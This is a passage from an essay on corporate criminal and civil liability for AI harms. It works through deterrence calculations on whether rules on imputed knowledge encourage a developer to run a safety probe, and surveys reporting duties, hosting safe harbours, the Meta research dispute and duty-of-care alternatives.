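Diamantis treats imputing knowledge to companies as a question of deterrence. A company weighs what it would gain from an offence against the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Governments usually adjust the penalty, but he points out that courts can cheaply change the chance of conviction by changing what counts as knowledge. Preventing every offence would cost too much, because each extra dollar of checking prevents less harm than the one before. A company should stop when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of harm. Some companies already spend a great deal on compliance. When he wrote, JPMorgan had three times as many compliance officers as the FBI had agents.

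He thinks *respondeat superior* leads companies to check too little, and that the willful blindness doctrine only partly corrects this. An executive who stops a company's lawyers and engineers from communicating keeps other people ignorant rather than herself, so willful blindness probably doesn't apply to her. The same would be true of a manager at the developer who stopped a probe's alerts from reaching the safety team.

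Diamantis expects the collective knowledge doctrine to cause the opposite mistake, where companies keep searching after the search has stopped being worth its cost. If a court will treat a company as knowing a fact anyway, the company may as well find it out.

The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen gives a reason to doubt this. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, introduced the idea that liability can discourage a company from policing its own staff. Policing deters some wrongdoing, but it also uncovers wrongdoing for which the company must then pay. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, illustrate this with a company that pays a fine F whenever the government catches an employee breaking the law:

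Without monitoring: 5 offences × 1/5 chance of detection × F = F

With monitoring: 3 offences × 1/2 chance of detection × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring

This company does better not to monitor, however large the fine. If a company keeps good records, the government can use them against it. Arlen and Kraakman mention the investment firm Princeton Newport, where the government found evidence of alleged wrongdoing in the firm's documents and its recordings of traders' phone calls.

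### The developer's costs under three rules

Arlen and Kraakman wrote about companies that are liable for every employee's offence, but their reasoning also applies to rules about knowledge. In the earlier example, a developer's model harms 100 patients a year by leaving a warning out of their discharge notes. The developer's probe would flag 80 of those notes, at a cost of $1.4 million a year. Staff would act on 70 of the alerts in time to prevent the harm and would read the other 10 without acting.

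The penalty for knowingly endangering a patient is $1 million. Prosecutors have a 10 percent chance of discovering and proving each case without probe records and a 50 percent chance with them. The calculation leaves out ordinary damages.

| What counts as known | Expected cost without the probe | Expected cost with the probe | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge: only what a person was aware of | 0 cases = $0 | $1.4 million + (10 × 50% × $1 million) = $6.4 million | Don't run it |
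| Constructive knowledge: also what a careful developer would have found | 80 × 10% × $1 million = $8 million | $1.4 million + (10 × 50% × $1 million) = $6.4 million | Run it |
| Collective knowledge, extended to everything in the developer's systems | 100 × 10% × $1 million = $10 million | $1.4 million + (30 × 50% × $1 million) = $16.4 million | Don't run it |

The probe would spare 70 patients in every row, but it is worth the developer's money only under the constructive rule. That rule excludes the 20 cases the probe misses, because a careful developer would have missed them too. The extended collective rule counts those cases, and the probe's records make them easier to prove.

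Heavier penalties would not correct this. If the penalty doubled, the developer would save more by running the probe under the constructive rule ($11.4 million with the probe, $16 million without) and lose more by running it under the collective rule ($31.4 million with the probe, $20 million without).

The collective rule gives the result that Diamantis predicts if the probe's records don't help prosecutors. If the chance of proof is 10 percent with or without the probe, running it would cost $4.4 million and leaving it off $10 million. The two choices would cost the same if the probe raised the chance of proof to about 29 percent. So the disagreement between Diamantis and Arlen depends largely on whether the company's own records are the main evidence against it. Kidney failure leaves other evidence, because the patient knows that something went wrong and her hospital has the prescription.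 If a model quietly favoured one company's drugs, the developer's monitoring might be the only evidence.

### Rewarding companies that look

Lawmakers can offset this effect by reducing penalties for companies that police themselves. In the example, a developer would have a financial reason to run the probe under the collective rule if doing so lowered its penalty from $1 million to less than about $570,000 a case.

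The United States has tried this with federal sentencing guidelines, adopted in 1991, that reduce a convicted company's fine if it had an effective compliance program, reported the crime or cooperated. Arlen (2012) argues in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* that the reductions are too small to make up for the greater chance of punishment that these steps bring. The reductions are smallest for large companies whose managers took part in the crime, the cases in which the government most needs help.

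Crimes by publicly traded companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before, which is indirect evidence that companies had not begun to find and report crimes sooner. In 1999 the Justice Department went further and encouraged prosecutors not to charge companies that policed themselves well.

Any calculation of a company's costs also assumes that its managers care about those costs. Coffee (2022) describes managers as the group least deterred and best able to monitor what a company does. A manager whose bonus depends on releasing a model this spring may care little about a penalty that shareholders will pay in five years.

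### Online services that must act on what they know

Some laws already tie an online service's duties to what it knows. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of it. The section expressly does not require providers to monitor their users or search for such material. It does not define actual knowledge, leaving open whether a provider knows about an image that its software has matched but nobody has opened.

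A provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces a fine. The U.S. Code (2022) set the maximum at $150,000 for a first failure and $300,000 for later ones. The *REPORT Act* (2024) raised these amounts, to $850,000 and $1 million for the largest providers. In theory, the fines make scanning less attractive, because a provider that never scans has nothing to report and can't be fined.

Some companies search on a large scale. NCMEC received about 36 million reports in 2023, more than 30 million of them from Meta's services. Under the same law, Apple filed 267. Their products differ, and Apple had dropped a plan to check photos uploaded to its cloud storage after critics objected on privacy grounds. An actual-knowledge rule leaves companies to choose whether to look, and the comparison suggests that some will if they have other reasons to, such as protecting their reputation.

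Two American rulings in the 1990s gave online services a reason not to review what their users posted. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe, which did not review what appeared on its forums, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it had no reason to know about. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy screened its users' posts. Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling the next year so that online services could moderate posts without taking on a publisher's liability.

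European law is similar. Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act protects a host, meaning a service that stores what its users upload, from liability unless it has actual knowledge of illegal content and fails to remove it quickly. For damages claims, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent also counts. In YouTube and Cyando (2021), a copyright case under an earlier law, the EU's Court of Justice held that a host must know about specific illegal content, and that a general awareness that some users upload pirated videos is not enough. The court added that YouTube did not lose its protection by using software to detect such videos.

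Article 7 of the Act says that hosts keep their protection when they search voluntarily, in good faith and with care. A host that ignores what it finds can still lose that protection. The same distinction between searching and ignoring the results seems right for probes. It is hard to tell how much effect Article 7 has had, because it has applied to all hosts only since February 2024, and YouTube had been scanning for pirated videos since 2007.

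### Whether lawsuits have discouraged research

The best-documented recent dispute about whether fear of liability leads technology companies to do less research involves Meta. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had restricted research on harm to children in virtual reality. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality business since the start of 2022.

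The next month, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not keep certain communications with its lawyers confidential. The communications appeared to show lawyers advising researchers to block or limit findings about teenagers in order to reduce the company's liability. Meta called these ordinary legal discussions and said that nobody had destroyed any findings.

This is evidence that lawyers at one company may have treated research as a legal risk. It doesn't show how many studies the company abandoned, whether lawsuits had more effect than leaks and bad publicity, or whether other companies responded the same way. OpenAI introduced its public reports on misbehaving models a year after the Raine family sued it, but a company can publish some findings while avoiding research that could produce others.

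Lawsuits can also make it harder for companies to remain ignorant of harm. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, reports that after an American jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive platforms that harmed a user, the law professor John Coates asked what the companies' directors would do with that fact. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors may not ignore clear warnings that their company is causing harm. A public verdict is such a warning, even if the company has done no research of its own.

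### The costs of treating everything as known

If a developer were treated as knowing everything its systems contained, a cautious developer would search all of it. For a chatbot, software and sometimes staff would go through conversations about people's illnesses, marriages and crimes. Most of the alarms would be false whenever the danger was rare.

A company that fears a penalty for not reporting will also report cases it is unsure about. The American reporting law sets fines for failing to report abuse material but none for reporting an innocent picture. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google flagged the picture, reported him and closed his account. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google did not restore the account.

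In 2025 Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images that it had found in data collected for training AI. It said it would rather report too much than miss a case. NCMEC complained that Amazon didn't say where the images came from, so police could do little with the reports. A hospital could react similarly to wide imputation by forwarding every automated flag to a doctor, who would then be treated as knowing the risks and blamed for them, but would have no time to read the flags.

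Requiring providers to search also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, not by private companies. If a law forced providers to search, or pressed them hard enough, courts might treat them as government agents and exclude what they found without a warrant. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected a defendant's argument that current statutes make providers government agents. Park (2025) asks whether the proposed Cooper Davis Act, which concerns drug crimes, would do so.

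Even voluntary scanning gives the police only limited access to users' files. The law firm ZwillGen reports that in *Lowers*, a court held that police had unlawfully opened a user's files without a warrant, even though the terms of service let the provider scan them. The conviction stood because the police found the evidence later, through steps too far removed from the unlawful search.

A rule that treated providers as knowing whatever a scan would have shown could therefore weaken the prosecutions it was meant to help. A probe for dangerous doses carries less of this risk because its purpose is to warn a pharmacist, not to collect evidence for the police.

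### Liability without proof of knowledge

Petrin would avoid most of these difficulties by asking whether the company as a whole took reasonable care, whatever its individual employees did or knew. Courts have already decided some AI cases in roughly this way. A tribunal in British Columbia, for example, held Air Canada responsible for incorrect information from its website's chatbot without treating the chatbot as a legal agent. Petrin's *Corporate Accountability for AI* presents this test of reasonable care as an alternative both to legal personhood for AI and to strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful.

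The EU's Court of Justice moved in this direction in a December 2025 case about Russmedia, which runs an online marketplace in Romania. Someone had posted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, which would normally protect a host. But the judges held that data protection law required the marketplace to identify advertisements containing such sensitive information before publishing them, and that the protection for hosts did not excuse it. It therefore no longer mattered whether Russmedia knew about this advertisement, but the drawback is that marketplaces must check what people post.

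A duty of care gives the developer a good reason to run the probe, since a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. But it also owes nothing to the 20 patients whose notes a reasonable probe would miss. Arlen and Kraakman warn that companies will then do too much of a risky activity, because they don't pay for all the harm it causes. They prefer a combined rule under which a company always pays something for the harm, and pays much more if it failed to police itself.

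Strict liability makes the developer pay for all the harm. Suppose each injured patient has a 40 percent chance of proving that the note caused a loss of $500,000, with or without a probe:

Without the probe: 100 × 40% × $500,000 = $20 million

With the probe: $1.4 million + (30 × 40% × $500,000) = $7.4 million

The developer would run the probe, but if patients needed its records to prove their cases, the problem Arlen identified would return. Petrin adds that strict liability for all AI is hard to justify because the dangers vary so much between uses. It might be warranted for a discharge assistant but not for a recipe program.

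### What is lost without the question of knowledge

Under strict liability, a developer that tested carefully and missed the flaw would pay as much for the same injuries as one that read a report about the missing warnings and sold the assistant anyway. The patients might not mind, since they would receive the same compensation either way, but a criminal conviction is also a public judgment that the company did wrong.

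Diamantis points out that the public already judges companies by what they knew. When Volkswagen's cars turned out to contain software that cheated emissions tests, the public wanted to know whether the company had known or whether, as it first claimed, a few rogue engineers had acted alone. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to knowingly committing offences. If careful companies could receive the same verdict, the public would learn much less about Volkswagen from it.

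*Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) argues, by contrast, that the law can express condemnation effectively only if companies are liable for all their employees' misconduct, because companies control the conditions in which employees make decisions. That argument is good when an employee has done wrong, but weaker when nobody has, as with the hospital's two agents, and the company has only been careless or unlucky.

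Lawmakers could keep a heavier penalty for actual knowledge, but if that were the only penalty, the developer would again save $6.4 million by not looking, as in the first row of the table. They would also need a separate duty to run reasonable checks, with an expected penalty of more than $6.4 million for neglecting it. Prosecutors could prove that the developer had no probe without showing what anyone knew. A developer that ran the probe and acted on every alert would then pay only the probe's $1.4 million cost.
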